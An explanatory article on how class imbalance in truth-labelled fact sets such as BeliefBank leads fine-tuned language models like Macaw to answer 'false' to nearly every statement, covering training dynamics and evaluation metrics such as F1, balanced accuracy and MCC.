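# Class imbalance in truth-labelled facts: why fine-tuned language models answer "false" to almost everything

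## What are truth-labelled facts, and why are most of them false?

A truth-labelled fact set is a collection of short statements, such as "an albatross is a bird", each labelled true or false. Researchers use these sets to check how much a language model gets right about the world, and sometimes to train it further. Macaw is a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI. *General-Purpose Question-Answering with MACAW* (Tafjord and Clark, 2021) reports that the version with 770 million parameters picked the right option for 82.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. But when Calanzone, Teso and Vergari trained that version on correct labels from BeliefBank, a fact set about animals and plants, it tended to call any statement false, as they report in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025). They had described the same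 result a year earlier in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), and attributed it to the data, in which about nine facts in ten are false.

### How a language model answers "true" or "false"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get a verdict on a statement, researchers rephrase the statement as a question and look at the probabilities of the possible answers. For the fact that an albatross is a bird, Calanzone and colleagues use

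p(fact is true) = p(next token is "yes" | "Is an albatross a bird?")

where the vertical bar means "given". Other affirmative tokens, such as "true" or "T", do the same job as "yes". If the likeliest next token is affirmative, the answer counts as "true", and if it is "no" or an equivalent, the answer counts as "false". A model can also produce a reply that fits neither group. In the Macaw experiments Calanzone and colleagues counted every such reply as "false", so a garbled reply and a confident "no" look the same in their results.

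The probabilities depend on whether the question lists the options. In an example from Tafjord and Clark, Macaw scores three possible answers to the question of what the largest animal in the world is. It gave whale a probability of 0.007, elephant 0.005 and mouse almost nothing, because most of the probability went to answers outside the list. When the question itself included the three options, the probability of whale rose to 0.999. Similarly, when a yes/no question states both options, their probabilities add up to nearly one. Picking the likelier answer then amounts to answering "true" whenever the probability of "true" is above one half. This cutoff is called the decision threshold.

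Supervised fine-tuning further trains a pre-trained model on questions paired with the desired answers. It adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from those answers. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "no", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives "no" a probability of 0.1.

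Class imbalance means that one label is much more common than the other in a dataset. Here π is the share of true facts in a set. A balanced set has π = 0.5, while BeliefBank has π of about 0.1, according to figures from Calanzone and colleagues.

### The construction of BeliefBank

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues built the dataset for *BeliefBank* (2021) to test a system that stores a model's answers in a memory and revises those that clash. To detect clashes, they needed both statements about the world and rules linking those statements.

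The researchers took the rules mainly from ConceptNet, a large public database of everyday knowledge in the form of triples such as (dog, HasA, tail). They chose 121 general concepts that occur more than 100 times in ConceptNet, leaving out obscure words and ambiguous ones like "bat". For each concept they collected the triples for six relations, which cover what a thing is, what it has, what it can do, what it is made of, what it is part of, and what properties it has. Each triple became a rule such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The "if" part is the antecedent and the "then" part is the consequent. The researchers then removed the wrong rules by hand, which left 1,836.

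Other rules state that two categories exclude each other. ConceptNet and WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, both arrange nouns in a hierarchy, with "dog" and "cat" side by side under a broader term. Kassner and colleagues assumed that nothing can belong to two such neighbouring categories, which they admit is an approximation. They found 388 pairs and wrote each as two rules (a dog is not a cat, a cat is not a dog), bringing the total to 2,612 rules.

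They also added weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or …", listing every concept that has a tail. They explain in an appendix that these rules were meant to discourage the trivial solution that everything is false. An implication fails only when its antecedent is true and its consequent is false, so a system that labels every statement false never breaks one. The backward rules penalise the system for labelling "a poodle is a dog" false while still labelling "a poodle has a tail" true.

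To produce the facts, the researchers next picked an entity, such as the poodle, and put it in place of X throughout the rules. A rule applied to one named entity is called a grounded constraint. They then identified the source facts, which no other statement in the network implies, and labelled them true or false by hand. They derived the remaining labels from the rules. For example, if a poodle is a dog and dogs have tails, "a poodle has a tail" is labelled true. Kassner and colleagues call the derived labels "silver" rather than gold because the rules have exceptions, so some labels can be wrong.

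They repeated this for 85 animals and plants and arrived at 12,525 silver facts. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) later counted 12,636 for the same 85 entities in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, and Calanzone and colleagues repeat that count. The difference is too small to affect anything that follows. A separate calibration set contains 1,072 facts about seven other entities.

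Kassner and colleagues state that the data is "purely for evaluation", and they used the 1,072 calibration facts only to choose how much weight to give the rules relative to the model's own answers. Mitchell and colleagues likewise used them to tune two settings of their method. Calanzone and colleagues turned the calibration facts into a training set. This change matters because a skewed test set is manageable in a way that a skewed training set is not. Kassner and colleagues knew that their set contained far fewer true facts than false ones, so they scored models with F1, which measures only how well a model handles the true class. Choosing a different score does not change the examples that a model sees during fine-tuning.

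### Why false facts outnumber true ones

Most of the skew in BeliefBank reflects something ordinary about categories. A thing belongs to a few of them and falls outside all the others. Take the poodle again and a dozen categories on three levels:

| Level | True of a poodle | False of a poodle |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of organism | animal | plant, fungus |
| Kind of animal | mammal | bird, fish, reptile, insect |
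| Kind of mammal | dog | cat, horse, rabbit |

Suppose that a person supplies a single label, that a poodle is a dog. Two implications (dogs are mammals, mammals are animals) add two more true facts. The exclusion rules then go to work on each level. Being a dog rules out three categories, being a mammal rules out four, and being an animal rules out two. The result is three true facts and nine false ones, so π = 0.25. (In BeliefBank itself an annotator would have labelled some of the nine directly, since nothing in the table implies that a poodle is a cat. The labels come out the same.)

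If exactly one category is true on each level, the share of true facts, π, is one divided by the average number of categories per level. With four categories per level, as in the table, π is a quarter, and with ten it is a tenth. Adding goats, whales and seven other mammals to the bottom row would add nine false facts about the poodle and no true ones, so a more thorough list of categories makes the set more skewed towards false facts.

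Exclusion rules probably don't account for all the false labels. BeliefBank has 776 exclusion rules for 121 concepts, or about six per concept, compared with about fifteen implications per concept. Each of the 85 entities has roughly 149 facts, so if nine in ten are false, each entity has about 134 false facts. A poodle is a dog, a mammal, an animal and perhaps a few other things on the list, and at six exclusions for each of these, the rules would yield a few dozen false labels. Some concepts surely have many more exclusions than average, but it seems likely that a good part of the false labels came from the hand-labelled source facts. Those would also be mostly false, because an annotator who checks a poodle against a list of concepts will write "false" most of the time.

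The same asymmetry holds far beyond animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of how databases handle missing and negative information, gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who studied at four educational institutions and did not study at thousands of others. The builders of knowledge bases record almost only true statements because the possible false ones are too many to list and most are of no interest. In ConceptNet, less than 2% of statements are negative, and many of those are like "a tree cannot walk."

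Skew can also come from the needs of training rather than from categories. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, each linking one entity to another, such as a person to a birthplace. Training only on true triples gives a model no examples of false ones, so its developers have to make some. *Enhancing PyKEEN with Multiple Negative Sampling Solutions for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (d'Amato, Diliso and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, negative sampling. Developers take a true triple, replace the entity at one end with another, and treat the result as false if the graph does not contain it. They also decide how many false triples to make. With k false triples for every true one, the share of true triples is π = 1/(1 + k), so making nine gives the same ratio that Calanzone and colleagues report for BeliefBank.

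Researchers often use many more than nine false triples for each true one. d'Amato and colleagues tried ratios from 1 to 100, and *KGPFN* (2026), a paper on a general-purpose model for knowledge graphs, uses 512 false samples for each true query, which makes π about 0.002. This imbalance need not do harm on its own, since d'Amato and colleagues found that the number of false triples made almost no difference to their models. But they trained those models to score true triples above corrupted ones, and they measured how often the correct entity ranked in the top ten. Ranking doesn't require a yes/no answer, so the finding does not carry over to a language model that has to say "true" or "false".

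Some sampled false triples are true, which is another weakness that hand-labelled ones lack. A graph may be missing a real fact, such as a person's birthplace. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) introduces a set of true and false triples drawn from FB15k, a well-known graph. It makes the false ones by swapping one element of a triple at random, and notes that their absence from the graph does not prove them false. False labels in BeliefBank have better evidence behind them, since each comes from a person's judgement or an exclusion rule, although the exclusion rules are approximate too.

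The direction of the skew therefore depends on how researchers assemble the data. Calanzone and colleagues had the opposite problem when they built a second training set directly from ConceptNet. The database supplied true properties of humans, dogs, cars and a few other things, so they had to add false ones, such as that a human can live underwater, to counter the imbalance.

### Macaw before fine-tuning

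Before it was fine-tuned on BeliefBank, Macaw erred mostly by answering "true" too often, which suggests that fine-tuning did not simply strengthen an existing habit of answering "no". When Kassner and colleagues tested this version on the silver facts, its recall (the fraction of true facts it answered "true") was about 98%, and its precision (the fraction of its "true" answers that were right) was about 54%. It recognised almost every true fact but also accepted many false ones, including "a poodle is a bathroom", "a poodle is a plant" and the claim that a pine is a vertebrate. Kassner and colleagues find the high recall unsurprising, since simple statements about common animals and plants probably appeared in Macaw's original training text.

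Macaw can have these scores and still reject most false statements. Suppose that 100 facts in a set of 1,000 are true. With 98% recall, Macaw accepts 98 of them and wrongly rejects two. With 54% precision, it also accepts about 83 of the 900 false statements, or 9%, and rejects the other 91%. Most of its errors are therefore false statements that it accepts. Precision is low mainly because the set contains so many false statements.

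The size of the lean towards "yes" also varies between studies. Kassner and colleagues report an F1 of about 69 out of 100 for the untrained model. Mitchell and colleagues, who asked questions in the form "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?", measured 83 for a Macaw model of the same size. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 83 requires a precision of at least 71%. The wording of the questions may account for some of the gap, but neither figure isolates its effect. Calanzone and colleagues measured 81 before any fine-tuning, so their starting model probably leaned towards "yes" less than the 2021 figures suggest.

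## How does cross-entropy training lead a model to answer "false"?

Macaw answered "true" too often before fine-tuning and hardly ever afterwards. Cross-entropy training can cause this large shift towards "false" when nine facts in ten are false.

### The best guess without reading the statement

Let y be 1 if a fact's label is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and let p be the probability that the model gives to "true". The cross-entropy loss for one fact is

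−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

which comes to −ln p for a true fact and −ln(1 − p) for a false one.

Now take a model whose output does not depend on the statement at all, so that p is the same every time. Over a set in which a share π of the facts are true, its average loss is

L(p) = −π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is (p − π) / [p(1 − p)]. It is negative below p = π and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at p = π. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) calls this the optimal constant solution, meaning the prediction with the lowest average training loss of any that ignores the input.

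When a tenth of the statements are true (π = 0.1), a model that gives every statement the same probability p of being true has the lowest loss at p = 0.1. That loss is 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5. Lowering p below 0.1 raises the loss, to 0.47 at p = 0.01 and about 0.69 at p = 0.001. Cross-entropy training therefore favours "probably false" over a near-certain "false". But researchers usually take the likelier of the two answers, so a probability of 0.1 counts as "false" for every statement.

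### Evidence against odds of nine to one

In practice a model's output does depend on the statement. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal model would combine the evidence in the statement with the share of true facts:

odds that the fact is true = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence when a statement is true, divided by its probability when the statement is false. The other factor is the prior odds, the odds that a statement is true before anyone reads it. At π = 0.1, the prior odds are 1/9.

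Suppose some feature of "a poodle has a tail" is five times as common in true facts as in false ones. In a balanced set, the odds would be five to one in favour of "true". With BeliefBank's ratio of one true fact to nine false ones, the odds are five to nine, so the probability of "true" is 5/14, or about 0.36, and the model answers "false". It would answer "true" only if the feature were more than nine times as common in true facts as in false ones.

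| Likelihood ratio | Probability of "true" at π = 0.5 | Probability of "true" at π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Before fine-tuning, Macaw's answers were roughly strong enough evidence to offset the class imbalance. In the 2021 figures, Macaw was between ten and eleven times as likely to answer "true" for a true fact as for a false one. Dividing that ratio by nine gives the odds that a fact Macaw called "true" was true. These odds correspond to a probability of 0.54, which is the same as Macaw's precision.

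A model can achieve a lower loss than it would by giving every statement the same probability of being true. If fine-tuning had taught Macaw only to attach the right probabilities to its old answers (0.54 to each "true" and about 0.002 to each "false"), its average loss would have been about 0.14, less than half the loss from the best constant probability. A model that gives every statement a probability of 0.1 is failing to use information that would have lowered its loss, and the ratio of true to false statements alone does not explain why.

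The other is that the margin is thin. If 8% of the facts were true instead of 10%, the same evidence would give a probability of 0.48, and Macaw would answer "false" every time without having lost any knowledge. The calculation is crude, since it treats all of Macaw's "true" answers as equally strong evidence, and the starting model that Calanzone and colleagues used probably had a wider margin. Still, it shows that a model can answer "false" to everything while its probabilities still separate true facts from false ones.

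### A correct probability with an unhelpful answer

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, of the statements it gives a 0.36 probability of being true, 36% should be true. Out of 100 such statements, answering "false" to all of them is right 64 times, and answering "true" to all of them is right 36 times. Answering "false" therefore makes the fewest errors, but it misses all 36 true statements.

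In that case the model's training may have gone well, and the fault lies in how its probability is converted into an answer. The probability of 0.36 is still useful, because it shows that these statements are much more likely to be true than the average statement, at 0.1. Kassner and colleagues used such differences by recording Macaw's confidence in each "yes" or "no" as the weight of that belief in their system's memory. A score based only on the final answers discards this information, while a lower decision threshold could recover some of the true statements that the model labels "false".

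Good calibration isn't guaranteed, however. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports simulations of linear classifiers with 1,000 training examples in 500 dimensions. The rarer the minority class was, the further the predicted probabilities were from the actual frequencies. A model that always answers "false" can still have well-calibrated probabilities, but researchers have to check the probabilities to know whether it does.

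### Ten facts, one of them true

Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss in many small steps. The network computes a score z for each statement and converts it into a probability that the statement is true, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z is p − y, where y is 1 for a statement labelled true and 0 for one labelled false. A statement labelled false therefore pushes the score down in proportion to p, and one labelled true pushes it up in proportion to 1 − p.

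With ten facts, one of them true, and the same p for all of them, the pushes add up as follows:

| p | Total push towards "false" | Total push towards "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The gradients from the true and false facts balance when the model gives "true" a probability of p = 0.1, which is again the optimal constant solution. Below that point, the gradient from the single true fact is larger than the combined gradient from the nine false ones.

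So far the model has only one number to learn. Now let the score of each fact be z = b + w, where b is a bias shared by all ten facts and w is a weight specific to that fact. The bias and weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the bias by −0.40, because all ten facts contribute to its gradient, but moves the true fact's weight by only +0.05. The true fact's score therefore falls by 0.35, even though its own label pushed it up.

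The true fact's probability keeps falling for eight steps, to a low of about 0.28. By then the false facts are at 0.15 and lower the bias less, so the true fact's own weight starts to rise faster than the bias falls. Its probability passes one half after 34 steps. Until then, the model answers "false" to all ten facts. If five of the ten facts were true, their effects on the bias would cancel at the start, and the model would classify every fact correctly after a single step.

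When the model first gets all ten facts right, the bias is still about −2.1. The model has no trained weight for an eleventh fact, so it would give that fact a probability of about 0.11 of being true. Although it has memorised its training facts, it would still answer "false" to anything new.

### Why real networks learn the label shares first

Real networks have many layers and no separate weight for each fact, but they learn in the same order. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, proved that networks with bias terms learn the average label before anything that depends on the input. Their proof covers linear networks, a squared-error loss and data with a certain symmetry. They also observed this phase in image networks that meet none of these conditions exactly. Two of these experiments used cross-entropy.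 One used two handwritten digits, one twice as common as the other, and the second used 40 attributes of faces, some much more common than others. In both, the outputs first moved towards the label shares.

As in the ten-fact example, this happens because every training example changes the bias, while only some change how the model uses any particular feature of the input. Rubruck and colleagues found that this holds even if the bias starts at zero, and that a bias in the output layer has the fastest effect.

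Rubruck and colleagues found that even image networks without bias terms learned the label shares first when trained on ordinary digits, which resemble one another as images. This early phase disappeared when they placed each kind of digit in its own part of a larger image, so that the kinds had no pixels in common. Yes/no questions about animals are closer to the ordinary digits, because they share most of their wording ("Is an albatross a bird?", "Is an albatross a fish?"). Whatever a model computes from the shared wording could therefore serve as a bias. This is an inference from the image experiments, and Rubruck and colleagues did not test it on language models.

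In 1993 Anand, Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka noticed that the rarer class contributes a smaller gradient in this early phase, and they proposed a training rule to compensate. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) developed a theory of the effect in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*. They call it the minority initial drop, because recall on the rare class falls at the start of training while overall performance improves. In one experiment with a 60:1 ratio, recall went to 1 for the common class and 0 for the rare class within the first epoch (one pass through the training data). About 200 epochs later, the network had still not begun to learn the rare class.

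Their theory gives a condition for avoiding the drop. Let C be the size of the common class's gradient divided by that of the rare class's, and let α be the angle between the two gradients. A small step lowers the loss on both classes only if

1 + C cos α > 0

At the start of training, C is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. With equal classes, the condition holds unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With nine false facts for every true one, it fails once the gradients are more than about 96 degrees apart, so even a mild conflict between the classes pushes the model towards "false". Later in training, the common class's gradient shrinks, C falls, and the model starts to learn the rare class.

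Small batches make the problem worse. Networks usually train on a few examples at a time. At π = 0.1, a batch of 16 facts contains 1.6 true ones on average, and nearly one batch in five contains none. Francazi and colleagues show that the gradient from so few examples points in a noisy direction, so the network learns the rare class more slowly even if the training rule gives both classes equal weight.

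### What happens if training stops early

The early phase matters because it can last a long time. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured its length in image networks trained on ten classes, one of which they had made rare. They recorded when training accuracy reached 90% overall and when it reached 90% on the rare class. They call the delay between the two, as a percentage of the time to the first, the catch-up overcost. When the rare class was one tenth the size of each of the others, the overcost was 275% for a network with about half a million parameters, 164% for one with 11 million and 90% for one with 42 million. If the largest network took ten epochs to reach 90% accuracy overall, it would take 19 to reach the same accuracy on the rare class.

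The size of the effect depends heavily on the data. It was 416% on census records in which high-income women made up 3% of the training examples, but only 45% on satellite images with a minority of the same size.

Stopping training once overall accuracy is high can therefore mean stopping too soon. Bachoc and colleagues tested this on a two-class problem with a 3% minority. Training stopped after 100 epochs when the criterion was 99% overall accuracy, and after 140 when it was 99% accuracy on the minority. Meeting the minority criterion took 600 epochs from a starting point chosen to be unfavourable. They conclude that early stopping and undersized models both tend to produce predictors that reflect only the majority.

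Unlike most of these networks, Macaw did not start from random weights, which should weaken the effect. The total push on a shared bias equals the number of facts times the gap between the model's average probability of "true" and π. The gap is 0.4 when that average is 0.5. Macaw answered "true" to about 18% of the statements in the 2021 test, so if its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, its gap was only about 0.08. The push towards "false" was then a fifth as strong, and it should have faded once the average probability reached 0.1. The bias alone gives a reason for Macaw to drift towards "false", but it doesn't explain why Macaw would start mislabelling facts that it had labelled correctly before.

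*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that training a model on facts it has stored poorly can lead it to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the relevant fact. If nine in ten facts in the training set are false, the generic answer is "false". *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* finds that models learn new facts much more slowly than facts that agree with what they already know. After a short fine-tuning run, a model would therefore have learned the generic answer but not the exceptions. Both papers concern question answering in general, not true/false labels, so they make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

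### Models that fit every training fact

More training corrects the early drift, but the model can still do poorly on new examples of the rare class. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained small networks on 30 two-class datasets with classes of unequal size. On most of them, training accuracy on the rare class fell to 0% in the early epochs, as the theory predicts, and later rose to 100%. But the networks had memorised the rare examples without learning what they had in common, so on new examples they remained much worse at the rare class than at the common one.

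*An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) explains why this happens in a simplified setting. Each example is a vector with far more dimensions than there are examples. The vector is the sum of a signal shared by the example's class and random noise specific to that example. A linear classifier is trained until it fits every example.

With two classes and no bias term, the classifier ends up comparing a new example with the sum of all the true training examples minus the sum of all the false ones. The shared signal of the true class grows in proportion to the number of true examples, N_T. The noise comes from every example in both classes, so it grows with the square root of N_T + N_F, where N_F is the number of false ones. The error rate on new true facts is then approximately

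Q( s N_T / √(N_T + N_F) )

where s is the strength of the signal and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

When s = 0.3, a classifier trained on 100 true and 100 false examples gets 1.7% of new true facts wrong. Adding 800 false examples, for a ratio of nine to one, raises this to 17%, because the extra examples add noise that outweighs the direction that identifies a true fact. As N_F grows further, the error approaches one half.

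The error on the rare class is higher if the classifier also learns a bias, and Mor and Carmon show that it then approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, whenever the classes differ in size. Similarly, a negative bias left over from training determined the answer for the eleventh fact in the earlier example. A remedy has to change more than the class weights in the loss, because reweighting has little effect on a model that already fits every example.

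Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In high dimensions, a classifier can use the noise in its training examples to move them to the correct side of the boundary, but it can't do this for new examples. Since the rare class lies closer to the boundary, more of its training examples need to be moved this way, and more of its new examples land on the wrong side. In a simulation with a 15% minority, the classifier had moved more than half of the minority's training examples up to the edge of the correct region. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained only a final layer on features from the language model BERT, using film reviews of which 2% were negative.

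It is less clear whether this applies to a fully fine-tuned language model. Macaw is large enough to fit all the BeliefBank calibration facts, but the theory assumes fixed features and random noise, and fine-tuning also changes the features. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and text, the results only partly matched their theory.

Testing the model on its own training facts can distinguish overfitting from the early drift towards "false". A model that has only learned how often each label occurs will answer "false" even to the true training facts, while an overfitted model will answer those correctly but fail on new facts.

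### When a skewed set should do no harm

Imbalance matters little if the classes are easy to tell apart. Mustapha and colleagues included a dataset on network intrusions that has 110 majority examples for every minority one. Its classes are almost completely separate, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. The neural network learned both classes at the same rate and did well on new examples of each. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios were large enough to outweigh prior odds of 1 to 110.

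The number of minority examples matters as well as their share. On a protein dataset with a ratio of 111:1 and about 1,290 minority examples, the network learned the minority class slowly but without the initial fall to zero. The fall did occur on a bacterial dataset with a milder ratio but only seven minority examples. At π = 0.1, the 1,072 calibration facts would include about 107 true ones, which is between the two datasets' minority counts.

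For their linear classifiers, Lyu and colleagues express this as a condition on the number of minority examples divided by the number of dimensions, times the squared strength of the signal. If this quantity keeps growing as the problem gets larger, the error on both classes goes to zero without any correction. If it shrinks, the uncorrected classifier eventually gets nearly every minority example wrong. A correction can still prevent this if the signal is moderately strong, but nothing does better than guessing if the signal is weak.

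Even a well-trained model needs test facts that resemble its training facts. In 2023, Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs moved towards the optimal constant solution as inputs became less like the training data. This held across eight datasets, including one of product reviews, with exceptions such as images altered to fool the network. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, which left the bias terms to determine the output. The BeliefBank experiments carry some of this risk because Calanzone and colleagues tested Macaw on entities absent from its training facts, assuming it would transfer what it had learned between similar entities.

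For a pre-trained language model, familiarity with the subject may matter more than having seen the fact during fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to classify answers to questions as correct or wrong. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all wrong in one version of the training set and all correct in another. Both resulting models could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly classified every answer as wrong, while the second increasingly classified every answer as correct.

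The fallback answer therefore depends on the share of true facts among those the model does not know, which may differ from π, the share in the whole set. Before fine-tuning, Macaw recognised nearly all of BeliefBank's true facts. By this account, it already knew most of them and should have kept answering "true" to them after fine-tuning.

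## What does F1 reveal that accuracy hides?

When nine facts in ten are false, a model that answers "false" to everything is 90% accurate, so accuracy does little to reveal that the model has stopped recognising true facts. F1, with "true" as the positive class, drops to zero. But F1 can mislead in other ways, especially when most of the test facts are true.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each answer belongs to one of four groups. A hit is a true fact that the model answers "true", and a miss is a true fact that it answers "false". A false alarm is a false statement that it answers "true", and a correct rejection is a false statement that it answers "false". Statisticians call these true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are hits or correct rejections. The other scores are

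precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If 100 of 1,000 facts are true, a model that always answers "true" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Accuracy | F1 |
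|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Always "true" | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 45 | 855 | 0.915 | 0.585 |
| Macaw before fine-tuning (2021 figures) | 98 | 2 | 83 | 817 | 0.915 | 0.70 |

Model A is invented, and the Macaw row uses the recall and precision from 2021. Macaw finds almost every true fact and model A finds 60%, yet both have the same accuracy, only 1.5 points above the model that always answers "false".

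The margin is small because each hit adds one right answer relative to the all-false model and each false alarm removes one. Accuracy therefore exceeds 0.90 only if hits outnumber false alarms. With 60 hits and 61 false alarms, accuracy would be 0.899, so a researcher choosing by accuracy would prefer the all-false model, which identifies no true facts.

Kassner and colleagues chose F1 to keep negative answers from dominating the score. Mitchell and colleagues did the same when they tested ConCoRD, their method for revising answers that contradict one another.

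### When a high F1 means little

A model can earn a respectable F1 without reading the statements. Suppose it answers "true" at random to a share q of them. Its precision is then π, the share of true facts, and its recall is q, so

F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

This rises with q. The best strategy for a model that knows nothing is to answer "true" every time, which gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). The score is low when true facts are rare and high when they are common:

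| Share of true facts (π) | F1 of always answering "true" | F1 of a model with model A's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

The model in the last column answers "true" to 60% of true facts and 5% of false ones in every row, so it distinguishes them equally well throughout. But once 80% of the facts are true, its F1 is well below that of a model that answers "true" to everything. A high F1 on a mostly true test set is therefore no evidence that a model can tell true facts from false ones.

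Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give a medical example in which 91 of 100 people are sick. A classifier correctly labels 90 of them as sick but also labels all nine healthy people as sick. Its F1 is 0.95, the same as if it had called everyone sick.

Even on a mostly false set, models that behave very differently can have the same F1. In the set of 1,000 facts, a model that answers "true" just ten times and is right each time has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, the same as that of a model that always answers "true".

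F1 also depends on which class a researcher treats as positive. The all-false model scores 0 on the true class but 0.95 on the false class, where it has perfect recall and a precision of 0.9. If a paper reports F1 without naming the class, readers can't tell which class the score is for.

The F1 formula does not include correct rejections. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists this among the flaws of F1, but accepts that the score is reasonable for someone who cares about only one class. The omission can be useful, and *F* (2020), a paper on how to interpret the score, gives the example of document search, where nobody is interested in how many irrelevant documents a search engine left out.

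Fact sets are similar in that the number of false statements about a poodle depends on how many categories the builders happened to list. If they added 9,000 absurd statements and model A rejected them all, its accuracy would rise to 0.99 but its F1 would stay at 0.585. But if model A accepted 5% of the new statements, as it did with the original false ones, its F1 would fall to 0.18, so F1 can also depend on the size of the false class.

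### Balanced accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation

No single score can fully describe a model's answers. A test set has a fixed number of true and false facts, so only two of the four counts, such as hits and false alarms, can vary independently. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) describe choosing a score as choosing how to reduce these two numbers to one, and argue that the choice should depend on the purpose of the test.

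Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on true facts and recall on false facts. Model A scores (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775. Both constant models score 0.5, whatever the share of true facts.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing "judges", which are language models that grade the output of other models. Their argument starts from how a judge distorts a comparison. Suppose a judge flags a share TPR of the bad responses and a share FPR of the good ones. If two models truly differ by Δx in how often they respond badly, the judge will measure a difference of

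Δy = (TPR − FPR) Δx

The factor TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A judge that never flags anything has a J of zero and gives every model the same score.

In one test by Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the responses were bad. One judge caught 76% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the good responses, while the other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 were all higher for the second judge, but balanced accuracy was higher for the first, 0.81 to 0.75. The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75% of cases, compared with 62% for F1. These results support using balanced accuracy to compare how often models misbehave, which is a different purpose from testing what a model knows.

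Balanced accuracy can be high even when most "true" answers are wrong. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) describes a classifier that finds 45 of 50 positive cases among 10,000 but also wrongly flags 995 negative ones. The classifier labels 90% of each class correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but only 4% of the cases it flags are positive. Its F1 is 0.08, and treating the other class as positive raises F1 to 0.95 without changing the balanced accuracy.

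*The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes the same criticism of balanced accuracy and prefers the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the labels and the answers:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.54 for model A but only 0.18 for the classifier with 995 false alarms. For a model that always gives the same answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman set the score to 0 in that case, because it approaches 0 if the empty counts are replaced with a tiny number that shrinks toward zero. MCC is −0.03 in their medical example, and they recommend it over F1 and accuracy in all scientific fields.

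Opitz (2024) is less convinced by MCC and shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that it changes with the class ratio and that an additional error can sometimes raise it. With model A's error rates, MCC is 0.54 when 10% of the facts are true, 0.59 at 50% and 0.44 at 80%. Balanced accuracy is 0.775 in all three cases.

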